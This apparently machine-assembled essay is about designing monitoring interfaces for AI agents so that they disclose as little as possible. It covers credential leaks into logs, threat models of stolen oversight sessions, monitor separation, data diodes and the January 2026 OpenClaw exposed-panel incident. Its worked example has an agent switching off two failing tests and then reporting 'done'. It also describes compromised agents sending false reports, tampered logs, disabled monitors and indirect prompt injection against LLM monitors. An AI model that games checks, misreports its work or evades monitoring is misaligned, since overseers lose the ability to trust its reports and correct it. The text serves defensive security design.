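# Least-disclosure design of monitoring interfaces for AI agents, and the security of oversight channels

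## What a monitoring interface shows and why it attracts attackers

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, calling tools or sending messages. People supervise agents through monitoring interfaces such as dashboards, status feeds, pages of logs and remote sessions. The interface is the part of the oversight channel that the overseer sees. TheKchannel is the whole path that carries information about an agent to its overseer and the overseer's decisions back. Anyone who breaks into it sees what the overseer sees, and can sometimes make decisions in the overseer's place. To limit what an intruder gains, least-disclosure design shows each viewer only what their supervisory task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. It is hard to know how much a designer can withhold before supervision becomes impossible.

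### From the terminal to the dashboard

An agent works in a loop instead of following steps that a programmer wrote down. The model reads the task and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before choosing again. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a study of the common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the example of booking a flight. The assistant asks the booking system which tools it offers, calls the search tool, receives a list of flights, and then either answers the user or continues towards a reservation. Nobody can write out the sequence of calls beforehand, because each call depends on the last result and users expect an agent that meets an error to try another way. Reading the code in advance therefore reveals little about what the agent will do, so people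 have to supervise it during the work or afterwards.

Suppose a small company asks an agent to deploy version 2.4 of its booking website to three servers. The agent runs the tests, builds the package, logs in to the first server, copies the files, restarts the site and checks that the page loads. It does the same on the second server. Before starting on the third, it stops to ask a person whether it may change the customer database.

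With one agent, that person can read along in a terminal, a text window that shows commands and their output. This quickly becomes impractical with more agents and longer tasks. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions that one developer had run with coding agents, containing 102,233 records. Nineteen sessions spanned more than a day. The developer returned 195 times to a session that had been idle for over half an hour, and each time had to work out from the transcript what had happened and whether the work was finished.

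In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced that reading with a single screen that has one row per project and shows an overview first, with details on demand. On 3 November 2026, one of their workspaces held 36 projects, ten of which were blocked or waiting for a decision, and the screen is mainly for finding those ten. At a much larger scale, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) presents a dashboard as the way to manage thousands of agents at once.

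Gathering projects into one dashboard also helps intruders, because hijacking it exposes every project on it, not just the one agent's work they could reach through a terminal. This risk became concrete in January 2026, when control panels for the agent OpenClaw were exposed on the internet.

### Five classes of information

Monitoring interfaces vary considerably in how much detail they show. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes one with several views of the same agent: a feed of its reasoning and tool calls, a chart of the time it spends on each task, a console with a turn-by-turn debug log, and previews of its files. Exposure is easier to judge when these contents are sorted by kind rather than by tab, and the deployment includes an example of each kind.

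| Class | On the screen | What the supervisor can find out | What an intruder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: the condition the agent or task is in now | "Waiting for approval" | Does anyone need to act? | A release is under way, and someone expects a request to approve it |
| Outcomes: what a finished task produced or changed | Version 2.4 runs on two servers; 212 tests passed | Did the update arrive in working order? | The third server still has whatever flaws the update repairs |
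| Commands: the instructions the agent executes, with their arguments | A login to an internal server; a line that switches off two tests | Did the agent take a shortcut? | The names of internal servers and the route by which software reaches them |
| Logs: the stored record of prompts, commands, tool results and messages | Everything above, plus customer records the agent read | Why did the agent do what it did? | Source code and customers' personal data |
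| Credentials: secrets that grant access, such as passwords, API keys and session tokens | The deployment key | Does the agent have the right access, and does it still work? | The key itself, enough to install other software |

Information about an agent's state and outcomes helps an attacker choose a target and a moment, but a credential lets the attacker act. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, describes the usual credentials as readable by the agent and the code running beside it, and usable from anywhere. A copy taken from a screen therefore works as well as the original. These credentials also tend to authorise far more than the task requires and to remain valid after it ends.

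Yet credentials should be the easy case, since a supervisor never needs to see the secret itself. An expired token blocks one of the demonstration projects that Ye and colleagues built, and the person in charge needs to know that the token has expired, but doesn't need to see it. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure connecting agents across organisations, makes this a rule for logs, which must never contain private keys and may contain administrative tokens, database paths and internal addresses only after redaction (removing or masking the sensitive text) or under a list of permitted fields.

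The harder problem is that the classes nest. A log contains commands, commands contain arguments, and an argument may be a password. Even text without a password can reveal a lot. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a file path that includes a user's name, a company and a legal folder, and ends in a document called "layoff_bob.pdf". A filter that looks for credentials would let this path through.

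### How credentials get into logs

A session record can capture a password without anyone deciding to record it, because whatever a tool prints goes into the text the model reads next, and the record keeps that text. In the 45 sessions, Khan and K S found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 records: 44 prompts from the developer, 654 messages from agents and 628 tool arguments. These are pattern matches, and some will be harmless. The stricter count is 208 matches with known token formats, from only five distinct tokens. Those five appeared so often largely because agents repeat secrets in their own messages and pass them into commands.

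Secrets reach a monitoring interface most directly through command arguments. If the deployment agent logs in to the database by typing the password after the command's name, any interface that displays commands displays the password. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 17,022 skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Of the 1,371 problems it attributes to developers' negligence, 110 involved secrets in command-line arguments, process parameters or web addresses.

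Environment variables, named values that the operating system hands to a program when it starts, are a common way to keep secrets out of code, but they don't keep those secrets from an agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that every tool process and sub-agent inherits them. One careless printout can then expose a secret. Xia and Park describe a debugging step that listed the running programs with their full command lines, one of which contained a raw cloud key as the fallback value for an environment variable. The listing stayed in the transcript for every later turn. A scanner that searches for the plain form "api_key=" followed by a value would have missed the key.

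Configuration files hold settings and, very often, keys. An agent that opens one to find out why a website cannot reach its database copies the whole file into its log. Users also expose these files. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), drawn from 230,935 recorded sessions, identifies the dominant form of credential leak as a user pasting an entire settings file into the prompt, with a brief request to continue from a failed run. A 2026 survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid.

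Error messages can also expose secrets. A failed database connection, for example, may produce an error containing the connection address, including the user name and password, and agent frameworks capture error output along with ordinary output. Errico and colleagues observe that an agent trying to fix such a fault treats any data within reach as potentially useful and may expose secrets while debugging. Console logs, debug output and similar printed responses accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 negligence problems that Chen and colleagues found. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access tokens, and the researchers confirmed in a sandbox that instructions planted in outside content could make the agent reveal them.

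These figures describe faulty skills, and most skills are not faulty in this way. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a search of roughly 48,700 skills in another registry, ClawHub. Of the 433 skills whose code showed signs of a credential near a print statement, only 22 printed a genuine secret. That number is a lower bound, mainly because the search looked only around print statements. When the search took in more lines around them, only one of 34 skills sampled from the additional matches was a real leak. Chen and colleagues ran their candidates with dummy credentials, which also catches secrets that appear only at run time, and confirmed leaks through output in 352 skills, about 2 per cent of the sample. Neither rate is high for a single skill, but a log collects the output of many tools over months. Even on the strict count,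 11 of the 45 sessions that Khan and K S examined contained a token.

### Least disclosure and its older relatives

Least privilege is the oldest of the ideas behind least disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Those rights included reading from the start, since the paper's glossary defines "authorize" as granting access to certain information. *The Model Hears You* (2025) illustrates the principle with a PDF reader, which doesn't need access to the microphone, and discusses it alongside "need to know", the intelligence services' practice of limiting classified material to staff who directly require it.

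Data minimisation, a principle from privacy law and practice, means collecting, keeping and passing on only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* distinguishes it from least privilege, which governs what permissions to grant rather than what data to release. A monitoring interface has to get both right, because a viewer's monitoring session (one logged-in connection and the rights attached to it) displays information and may also carry permission to approve a database change. Least disclosure limits the information displayed to what a particular task needs, a standard it takes from least privilege.

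"Least disclosure" is not an established name in writing on agent monitoring, though the idea is common there. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating it in full. It holds that a party should have access to the fewest records, in the least detail, necessary for its legitimate objectives. A regulator, for example, might get summary statistics by default and identifiable records only after showing a compelling need. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) calls the practice "minimization". *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a "data minimizer" that withholds information from the agents themselves, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for records "minimal enough for privacy". *Trust Brokerage Systems for the Internet*, an older work on sharing personal records, uses the term "the principle of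 least information". The narrowest version is "state only", in which a feed shows an agent's state but none of the content of its work, as in the proposed Agent Status Protocol.

Even that version discloses something. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) formalizes this for machine-learning services. A user must reveal at least the computation's intended result, Y, and so cannot hide anything that follows from Y. For a sensitive attribute S, the "fundamental leakage" is Pr[S = Ŝ(Y)], the probability of guessing S correctly from Y alone. On a monitoring screen, Y is whatever the supervisor has to know. If Y is "waiting for approval", S might be that a release is planned for tonight, and redacting the rest of the page will not hide S while Y is visible.

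### Too little and too much

When the deployment finishes, its state is "done" and its outcomes are version 2.4 on three servers and 212 tests passed. There were 214 tests, but the agent switched off the two that failed. A supervisor who sees only state, or only state and outcomes, cannot tell this deployment from a sound one.

The status "done" is an agent's own report of its work, and agents often give it without checking that work. Khan and K S looked at 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing files. In 186 of them (57.8 per cent), the agent ran no check of any kind between editing the files and marking the item complete. The unchecked work may still be correct, and the sample comes from one developer, but a dashboard that showed those items as finished would only be repeating the agents' claims.

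Ye and colleagues address part of this by having agents write a short receipt for each result. Their software accepts a receipt only if the supporting files are inside the project and match their recorded hashes, which are values computed from the files' contents. A match shows that a file is unchanged, but the user has to open it to check whether it supports the claim. The standing instructions also ask agents to keep credentials and raw data out of receipts. This relies on agents complying, and agents of the same kind repeated secrets hundreds of times in the sessions Khan and K S studied.

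A monitoring interface that shows the supervisor everything also gives the supervisor a copy of everything worth stealing, including source code, customer records and the deployment key. Oswal describes this problem in systems that approve agents' actions. These systems need enough detail to decide on an action and must record enough for an auditor, so they accumulate the most heavily regulated data in a log designed to resist deletion. Chan and colleagues see the same tradeoff in logging generally, where more detail makes logs more useful but increases the risk to privacy.

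Oswal's solution is to show a fact about the data instead of the data itself, since a decision often depends only on that fact. Whether an agent may send email outside the company depends on the domain of the address, so the interface need not show the name before the @ sign. Likewise, the person approving the database change could decide from the name of the table and the number of rows affected. This works well for questions that someone has thought of in advance. But unless someone had thought to ask whether the agent disabled any tests, the supervisor would learn about the two missing ones only by reading the commands.

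## How a compromised monitoring session is modelled

The harm an attacker can do through an oversight channel depends on which part of it the attacker controls. Security engineers estimate this harm by threat modelling, in which they list what a system must protect, identify which parts an attacker could control, and work out what an attack from each part would achieve.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to oversight itself. Most of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and they treat human oversight as an IT application with logins, data flows and levels of privilege. They start from the three standard properties of computer security. For a monitoring interface, confidentiality means that only the right people can read it. Integrity means that the information it shows is accurate and that the decisions sent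 through it come from the overseer. Availability means that the overseer can see the agents and stop them. The paper adds four conditions from earlier research on effective oversight: overseers must understand the system, be able to intervene in it, control their own actions and have the right intentions. An attacker can therefore defeat oversight without touching the AI or its software, for instance by bribing the overseer.

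### Five attacker positions

| Position | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a read-only session | Loses everything the session can display, including stored history | No direct loss, since the thief cannot alter or approve anything | No direct loss, since the overseer keeps the view and the stop button |
| Thief of a session that can approve or command | Loses the same, plus whatever the thief can order an agent to fetch | Approvals and commands go out in the overseer's name | The thief can halt agents, and may be able to lock the overseer out |
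| Attacker in control of the monitoring server or log store | Loses every viewer's data at once | The screen can show "all is well" whatever the agents do, and the attacker can rewrite the record | The view and the stop button can both go dead |
| Compromised agent that sends false reports | Loses what the agent can already read, but nothing more through the monitor | That agent's "done" or "healthy" is false | The stop button works, but nobody sees a reason to press it |
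| Insider with valid access | Loses whatever the insider's role can read, with no break-in to detect | False approvals, and altered records if the role allows editing | Alerts go unanswered, or the insider never sends the stop command |

Ditz and colleagues put deception first among the ways to steal a session. In their example, hospital staff can log in from home to the system for checking an AI's readings of eye scans, and an attacker posing as the IT department emails them to ask for their login. With a read-only session, the thief can violate patients' privacy but can't change the doctors' decisions. If the session also allows approvals, the software attributes every decision the thief makes to the doctor.

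Shared logins make false approvals harder to trace. Errico and colleagues describe organisations that give all employees one access token, so the audit log records every action under the same identity. Investigators then cannot tell the thief's approvals from the employees', and replacing the token means updating everyone's configuration. *Agent Authenticator* treats missing attribution as a separate class of failure, in which nothing binds an action to the person who authorised it.

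An attacker who controls the monitoring server does not need anyone's session, because every session draws on the same store. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a related case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets its customers had stored for their applications and advised them to replace their credentials. Although this was a secrets store rather than a monitoring server, a log store that accidentally collects credentials also concentrates them in one place.

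An attacker who controls the server also controls what overseers see, and can stop them from seeing anything. Ditz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outage. If attackers overload the oversight software, overseers no longer understand what the AI is doing. If attackers cut the network connection to overseers at a different site, those overseers also lose the power to intervene. In both cases the agents keep working unless they were designed to stop.

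A compromised agent is harder to detect than a screen that has stopped working. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that such an agent may stay available and keep producing plausible routine output, so a check that it is running and responding will find nothing wrong. Unusual sequences of tool calls and suspicious messages to other agents are better signs, but a status feed does not include them. Availability can also suffer while every screen still works. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists an excess of alerts and approval requests as a threat because it can overwhelm the people or programs meant to respond.

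The insider may be bribed or threatened, and Ditz and colleagues note that the power to alter log files would let such a person hide what they did. Their hospital example also involves a conflict of interest, because the doctors who use the AI's diagnoses also oversee it, and one of them might neglect a check that would reveal the doctor's own mistake. Access controls don't help here because the access is legitimate. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing privileged access to logs with outgoing network traffic, so that a large read followed by a large transfer to outside storage raises an alarm. This can catch bulk copying, but not someone who reads one deployment key and writes it down.

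### What one stolen session opens

Attackers use the access they gain to get more. For example, someone who steals a read-only session that displays a deployment key can use the key to deploy software. The table above cannot represent this, but the following model can. It is a simple illustration devised for this purpose and does not come from the published work.

Let F₀ be the set of fields a monitoring session can read and A₀ the set of actions it can take. For any set of fields F, let C(F) be the live credentials that appear in them. Let R(K) be all the fields that a set of credentials K allows its holder to read, and W(K) all the actions that it allows. Each round adds what the credentials found so far make possible:

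Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ R(C(Fₙ))

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ W(C(Fₙ))

The rounds end when neither set grows. They must end because the sets never shrink and the number of fields and actions is finite. The theft exposes the final sets, F* and A*.

Suppose a thief has a read-only session that shows the log of the agent that deploys version 2.4 of the booking website. A₀ is empty because the session gives the thief no power to act. The log contains the deployment key, so the first round adds the files on three servers and the power to install software there. One of those files contains the database password, so the second round adds the customers' records and the power to change them. If the records contain no further credentials, a third round adds nothing and the process stops, with the thief in control of the servers and the database. A scope called "read", such as OpenClaw's, limits A₀ but does not guarantee any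 limit on A*.

If the session shows only the agent's state, C(F₀) is empty and the process stops at once, with F* equal to F₀.

Designers can change any term in the model. Showing less shrinks F₀. Redaction and expiry both remove credentials from C(F₀), since an expired credential is not live. Narrower permissions shrink R and W, so a stolen key opens one server instead of three. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes a vault that keeps keys out of the text the language model reads, so a log of that text would have no keys to redact.

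The model assumes the worst case for stolen credentials, in which the thief finds every credential, each one works from the thief's own computer, and nobody revokes any of them in the meantime. However, it understates what a thief can see through a session that can command an agent, because the agent can open files without the thief needing a credential. For these sessions, R has to cover actions as well as credentials.

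### Twelve agents and ninety days of history

The size of F₀ depends heavily on how much history a session can show. Suppose a company runs 12 agents, each executing 200 commands a day. The monitoring interface shows the last 90 days of commands, and on average one command in 1,000 contains a live credential. A thief holds a session for one hour and can copy everything the interface shows.

The history contains 12 × 200 × 90 = 216,000 commands and about 216 credentials. If the interface shows only the last day, the thief gets 2,400 commands and two or three credentials. The last column below is based on the assumption that credentials are scattered independently, so the chance of finding none in n commands is 0.999ⁿ.

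| What the session shows | Past commands exposed | Expected live credentials | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, 90 days back | 216,000 | 216 | Practically certain |
| Commands, 1 day back | 2,400 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Status only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The length of the theft hardly matters in this example, because the agents add only about 100 commands during the hour if they work around the clock. If the session expired after five minutes, the thief would miss roughly 92 of those but could still take the whole history by copying it fast enough. Copying it within the hour takes 60 commands a second, which is easy for a script but impossible for a person scrolling. Limiting the retrieval speed would therefore help. If each session could retrieve at most 1,000 commands an hour, the thief would get 1,000 commands and about one credential, while a supervisor who read a command every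 four seconds would never reach the limit.

Shortening the history from 90 days to one cuts the number of credentials the company must replace from 216 to two or three. On these assumptions, the company still needs redaction, because the thief has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one credential, and a single credential can start the chain that ends in the customer database.

The rate of one in 1,000 is the weakest assumption. Khan and K S found only five distinct tokens in about 100,000 records. At that rate, 216,000 commands would contain about 11, and one day's commands would have an 11 per cent chance of containing any. Records are not the same as commands, and a search for known formats misses ordinary passwords, so the true figure for such sessions could be higher. Whether a one-day history is adequate protection depends on whether the chance is closer to 11 per cent or to the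 91 per cent implied by one in 1,000, and a company can find out only by searching its own logs.

How many credentials in an old log still work is also uncertain. Only about 9 per cent of the secrets in the survey of public configuration files cited in *Agent Authenticator* were valid. If the one-in-1,000 rate counted secrets of every kind and only that share were live, the 90-day history would yield about 19 working credentials. Other evidence suggests that secrets last well beyond 90 days. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identified 1,748 valid keys that had been exposed on the web for 12 months on average. About half disappeared within two weeks once the researchers began notifying those responsible, but no such researcher is looking for keys in a private log. The credentials that people paste into agents' prompts are also likely to be live when the log records them, since, according to *Cybersecurity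 AI (CAI) Dataset*, the agent uses them on its next tool call.

Deleting the log entry does not disable the key. Chen and colleagues found that secrets that developers had removed from 107 original code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. After a theft, the company has to revoke every credential that the session could display, even if it cannot show that the thief viewed it.

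An intruder also learns information other than credentials. In 1,758 sessions (0.76 per cent) of the same CAI dataset, users pasted in details of live systems, such as internal hostnames and the names of storage areas. These details add nothing to A*, but an intruder could use them to identify where a credential might be accepted.

### Published threat lists

Published lists of threats to AI agents cover much of this topic, but they mostly describe each threat separately, without connecting them. The longest, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), describes 193 threats in nine categories. Several of its entries on dashboards and approval records show where the simple model needs more care.

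One such entry concerns technical details that an interface hides until the viewer expands them. Developers tend to regard these debug views as protected, but they often contain tokens and database addresses. Another concerns labels for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. A page may mask an account number on the screen but include the full number in the screen-reader label. F₀ must therefore include everything the server sends to the viewer's browser, whether or not the page displays it. Redacting data in the browser protects it from someone looking over the supervisor's shoulder, but not from someone with access to the session.

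Links raise a similar problem. Interfaces for approving an agent's actions often link to supporting evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these links can open material the reviewer's role should not let them see. In the model, such a link belongs in C(F₀) because it works as a credential, even though it contains no secret. For example, the person approving the change to the booking database might open a link meant to show the affected table and see every customer in it. Checking the viewer's permission again when the link opens would prevent this.

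The approval trail is valuable to an attacker even without links. It records each request, the evidence examined, the agent's confidence and the reviewer's comments, because auditors want to see how the organisation reached its decisions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these records can also reveal how a company sets prices or recognises fraud, including the cases where its rules work badly. The company cannot revoke this information after a theft, as it could a password.

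Two further entries concern what a viewer can infer from a dashboard that covers several agents. First, showing a customer-service agent next to a finance agent and a personnel agent lets one viewer connect information that the organisation meant to keep apart. Second, the pattern of which agents are active together can reveal how the business works, even if the screen never shows the content of their work. If the legal and finance agents both become busy every night for a week, a thief may guess that a deal is near. The status-only row for the 12 agents in the example should therefore read "no commands and no credentials", not "nothing".

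Nguyen and colleagues also warn against showing too little. Their list includes dashboards that give "Processing data" and "Updating records" the same visual weight, so an overseer cannot tell an agent that is reading a file from one that is changing a database. Labelling the current action as read-only or not would disclose very little to a thief and would help the overseer decide which agent to check first.

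The list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of risk, because its entries are plausible but it doesn't show how often any of them happens. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, which produced about 1,700 candidates, and a professional with a certificate in agentic AI did the first review. The comparison with existing guidance is more informative. The three authors scored 16 security frameworks against their list on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. On data leakage, the frameworks averaged 1.34, the second-lowest of the nine categories.

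Errico and colleagues devote much less space to the monitoring layer and focus mainly on integrity. They call logs, dashboards and evaluation pipelines high-value assets because an adversary who tampers with them or suppresses events can make a compromised agent look harmless. This adversary corresponds to the attacker who controls the server or log store. They draw on the MAESTRO framework, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides into seven layers, including one for evaluation and observability. Besides tampering, Huang lists leaks of sensitive data through logs and dashboards, and attacks that disable monitoring, as threats to that layer.

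To counter tampering, Errico and colleagues recommend logs that reveal any change. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a value computed from the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the values after it no longer match. The company has to keep a recent value somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because someone who controls the whole store could otherwise recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards. The chain protects only what reached the log, and it cannot show whether a report was false when the agent sent it.

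Tamper-evidence does not keep a record confidential, and the record that Errico and colleagues want to protect contains the user's prompt, any available reasoning from the agent, the name and parameters of each tool call, and the complete response. They ask for secrets and personal data to be redacted and replaced with a note of the type, location and method of detection. An investigator could then see that a password appeared in a command without learning the password. Everything else in the response remains in F₀.

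### Separating the monitor from the agent

A hash chain cannot stop an agent from changing the settings of the program that monitors it. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes to prevent this through the structure of the system. The proposal adapts intrusion detection, which watches computers and networks for signs of a break-in, to the work of AI agents. The monitor compares records of what happened with a list of what should have happened, such as an approval before a database change.

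In this design, data passes from the agent to the monitor, but the agent has no authority over the monitor's list of expectations, configuration, credentials, stored evidence or running state. Brömme also divides authority within the monitoring system. The components that record events may not rewrite the expectations, and a monitor that reports a problem may not adjust its own rules in response. A change to the rules needs a proposal and an authorisation, and the old version stays on file. Otherwise, a monitor that raised too many alarms about skipped approvals could end up with a rule that no longer required approvals.

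This structure helps prevent a false "all is well" because it gives missing evidence its own status. Suppose that by the end of the deployment the monitor should have records of six events: a test run, a finished package, an update on each of three servers, and an approval for the database change. It has all of them except the approval. Brömme's monitor marks the approval "unobserved" if the system that records approvals was working throughout, and "unknown" if that system was down for part of the time. It never treats the missing record as success or as proof that nobody gave approval, since someone might have approved the change by telephone.

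Brömme also defines a ratio, Cₜ = Mₜ / |Dₜ|, where Dₜ is the set of events that should have happened by time t and Mₜ is the number of those events the monitor has observed. Here the ratio is 5/6, or about 83 per cent, whether the approval is unobserved or unknown. A dashboard showing only the percentage would hide the difference between a missing approval and a broken recorder, so Brömme wants the categories reported separately. If no events are due yet, the ratio is undefined, so an idle monitor cannot show 100 per cent.

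The ratio also depends on whether the right expectations were written. A rule that the test run must include 214 tests would catch the agent that switched off two of them, but a rule that only requires a test run would not. Brömme lists harmful activity that the expectations don't cover among the causes of missed detections.

Even with these separations in place, Brömme holds that hostile input can affect the monitor, because it still has to read what the agent produces. Many monitors use a language model to interpret documents and messages, and the model may treat text inside a document as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent had permission to write the document and followed the approved process, a check of the process will find no fault. One-way communication stops the agent from reaching the monitor's settings, but the document still arrives through the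 channel the designers intended it to use.

Brömme gives as little power as possible to the component that reads the records. Simple, hardened software first captures the raw records and puts them into a standard form. A language model may then analyse them in isolation, and other software treats its conclusion as a claim with a known origin. The model cannot change the rules, see the monitor's credentials, delete evidence or stop an agent. Fixed rules determine how much weight its claim gets. In particular, a model that has read the agent's own output does not count as independent confirmation of what the agent did. Brömme relies instead on sources such as the gateway that carried the tool call or a receipt from the service that received it.

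This limits what a misled model can do, but a false claim can still affect the result wherever the rules let such claims count. Brömme states that the system offers no meaningful assurance if one attacker controls the agent, all the sources of observation and the list of expectations. A compromised monitor can also issue a correctly formatted false finding, so Brömme recommends separate control of the monitor's keys and periodic checks by people or outside parties. The paper presents a conceptual design without an experiment, so we don't know how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

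Separating the monitor from the agent also does not protect against a thief with a monitoring session. The thief can read everything that reaches the monitor, and a system that collects evidence from several independent sources holds more of it than one that relies on the agent's own reports. Brömme acknowledges that observation has to be balanced against data minimisation, access control and limits on storage. In the exposure model, the separation makes the contents of F₀ more trustworthy but does not make F₀ smaller.

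### One-way gateways in industrial control

Operators of power stations and factories want to monitor their machinery remotely. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's cyber security agency and its partners abroad, counts remote monitoring among the benefits of connecting such systems but warns that the connections introduce risks. Operators have a physical device for one-way monitoring, called a data diode or unidirectional gateway, which lets data through in one direction only.

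The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, presents these gateways as an alternative to firewalls. It describes a plant as a stack of layers, with the machinery and its controllers at the bottom and business networks towards the top. A gateway between layers 2 and 3 can protect layers 0, 1 and 2 from an attack that begins higher up. People on the higher layers can still read a boiler's temperature, but someone who breaks into their network cannot send the boiler an instruction. According to the lecture notes *OT Security Notes* (2026), software attacks cannot bypass this restriction because the hardware enforces it.

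Data flows from the watched system to the watcher in both designs, but the industrial gateway mainly protects the watched system from a compromised watcher, while Brömme's separation protects the watcher from a compromised agent. A company that put a data diode between its agents and its dashboard would therefore gain a protection that Brömme's rules alone do not provide. An intruder who controlled the monitoring server could not send commands through the diode to the agents, so the hardware itself would keep A₀ empty. The intruder could still use credentials found in the log on any reachable service that accepts them. Hostile text would still reach the monitor, since it travels in the direction the diode permits.

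Industrial monitoring is also easier than monitoring an AI agent. NIST notes that traffic in a plant is more repeatable and predictable than ordinary network traffic, which makes anomalies easier to detect. A boiler sends the same few measurements all day, so an engineer can specify in advance what may cross the gateway. An agent's overseer may need to see text that nobody anticipated.

The biggest drawback of a one-way gateway is that it cannot carry a stop command to the agents. OT Security Notes warns that data diodes cannot replace the connections engineers use for remote access. Approvals have the same problem, since an agent waiting for permission to change a database needs to receive an answer. A company could add a second path that carries only a stop command. Someone who stole access to that path could halt the agents, which would be disruptive, but could not read their logs or give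 them any other command. Approvals need a path that can carry more, though it can still be limited to a yes or no on one specific request.

Plants also prepare for losing the connection. NIST describes equipment that moves to a known safe state when something fails, which can include losing contact with the network. The equivalent for an agent is to pause before any action that needs approval if it cannot reach an overseer. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that approval requests that time out be rejected instead of automatically approved. But anyone who can cut the connection can then halt the work. NIST advises operators to define in advance how much disruption their equipment can tolerate before it shuts down. For the booking website, that might mean letting the agent finish copying files to the second server while the overseer is out of contact, but not letting it touch the customer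 database.

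## The exposed OpenClaw control panels of January 2026

Unlike a one-way gateway, OpenClaw's control panel both shows what the agent has done and sends it commands. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, raised trademark concerns. By the end of that week it had become OpenClaw, and accounts of the incident use all three names.

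A program called the gateway runs the assistant and serves the panel as a web page. OpenClaw's *Control UI* (2026), the guide to the panel as it stood on 1 February, summarises the panel's contents as "chat, nodes, config". The chat holds conversations with the agent and accepts new instructions. Nodes are other devices, such as phones, that the agent can use. The configuration file sets the agent's rules and, in January, held the keys to its connected accounts in plain text. Putting all this on one page suits a person who is user, supervisor and administrator at once, but it also lets anyone else who gets in read the logs, take the credentials and act through the agent.

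By default, the gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that for remote access the documentation recommended an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login to that computer. Many owners put the panel directly on the internet instead.

### What O'Reilly found

In late January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's article, reports that the panels gave attackers easy access to credentials, conversation histories and command execution on the owner's behalf. It attributes this to misconfiguration and to development defaults that owners had left in place. *Moltbot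 security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) makes the narrower claim that outsiders could see such material "in multiple cases".

Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* quotes O'Reilly on what one open panel exposed. A visitor could read the complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used, and download months of private messages and attachments from all the connected platforms. The visitor could also message the owner's contacts as the owner and insert messages into ongoing conversations.

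O'Reilly added that a visitor to the panel could manipulate what the owner saw, because the owner's messages passed through the agent. An attacker would normally need control of a monitoring server to do that, but here the panel's ordinary functions were enough. The attacker could also send stolen data out through accounts the agent already used, where it would look like normal traffic.

### Why a stranger could look local

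A program can check the address a connection comes from. Connections that start and end on the same computer use a reserved address, 127.0.0.1, which nobody can use from outside. If the program trusts that address, owners don't have to log in on their own machines. This is safe as long as only the owner can connect from there.

A reverse proxy breaks that assumption. It receives visitors' requests for a website and forwards them to the application behind it, often to add encryption. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the application, every forwarded request arrives from 127.0.0.1, wherever the visitor is. According to the security company Tenable, a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw's gateway let outside visitors past the login when the gateway sat behind a common proxy such as Nginx.

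Owners were unlikely to notice the problem, because the panel would let them in without a password at home, as expected, and nothing on the screen would show that a stranger could get in the same way. A proxy can pass on the visitor's real address, but the application must know which proxies to trust, since anyone can put a false address in a request.

Requiring everyone to log in is simpler. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Control UI*, a direct local connection no longer bypasses the gateway's token or password. The token is a long secret string used like a password.

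### From viewing to credentials to commands

MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, recorded the incident as case AML.CS0048 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE dates the case to 25 January, while *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*, a report by the security vendor Xcitium, dates the discovery to 23 January.

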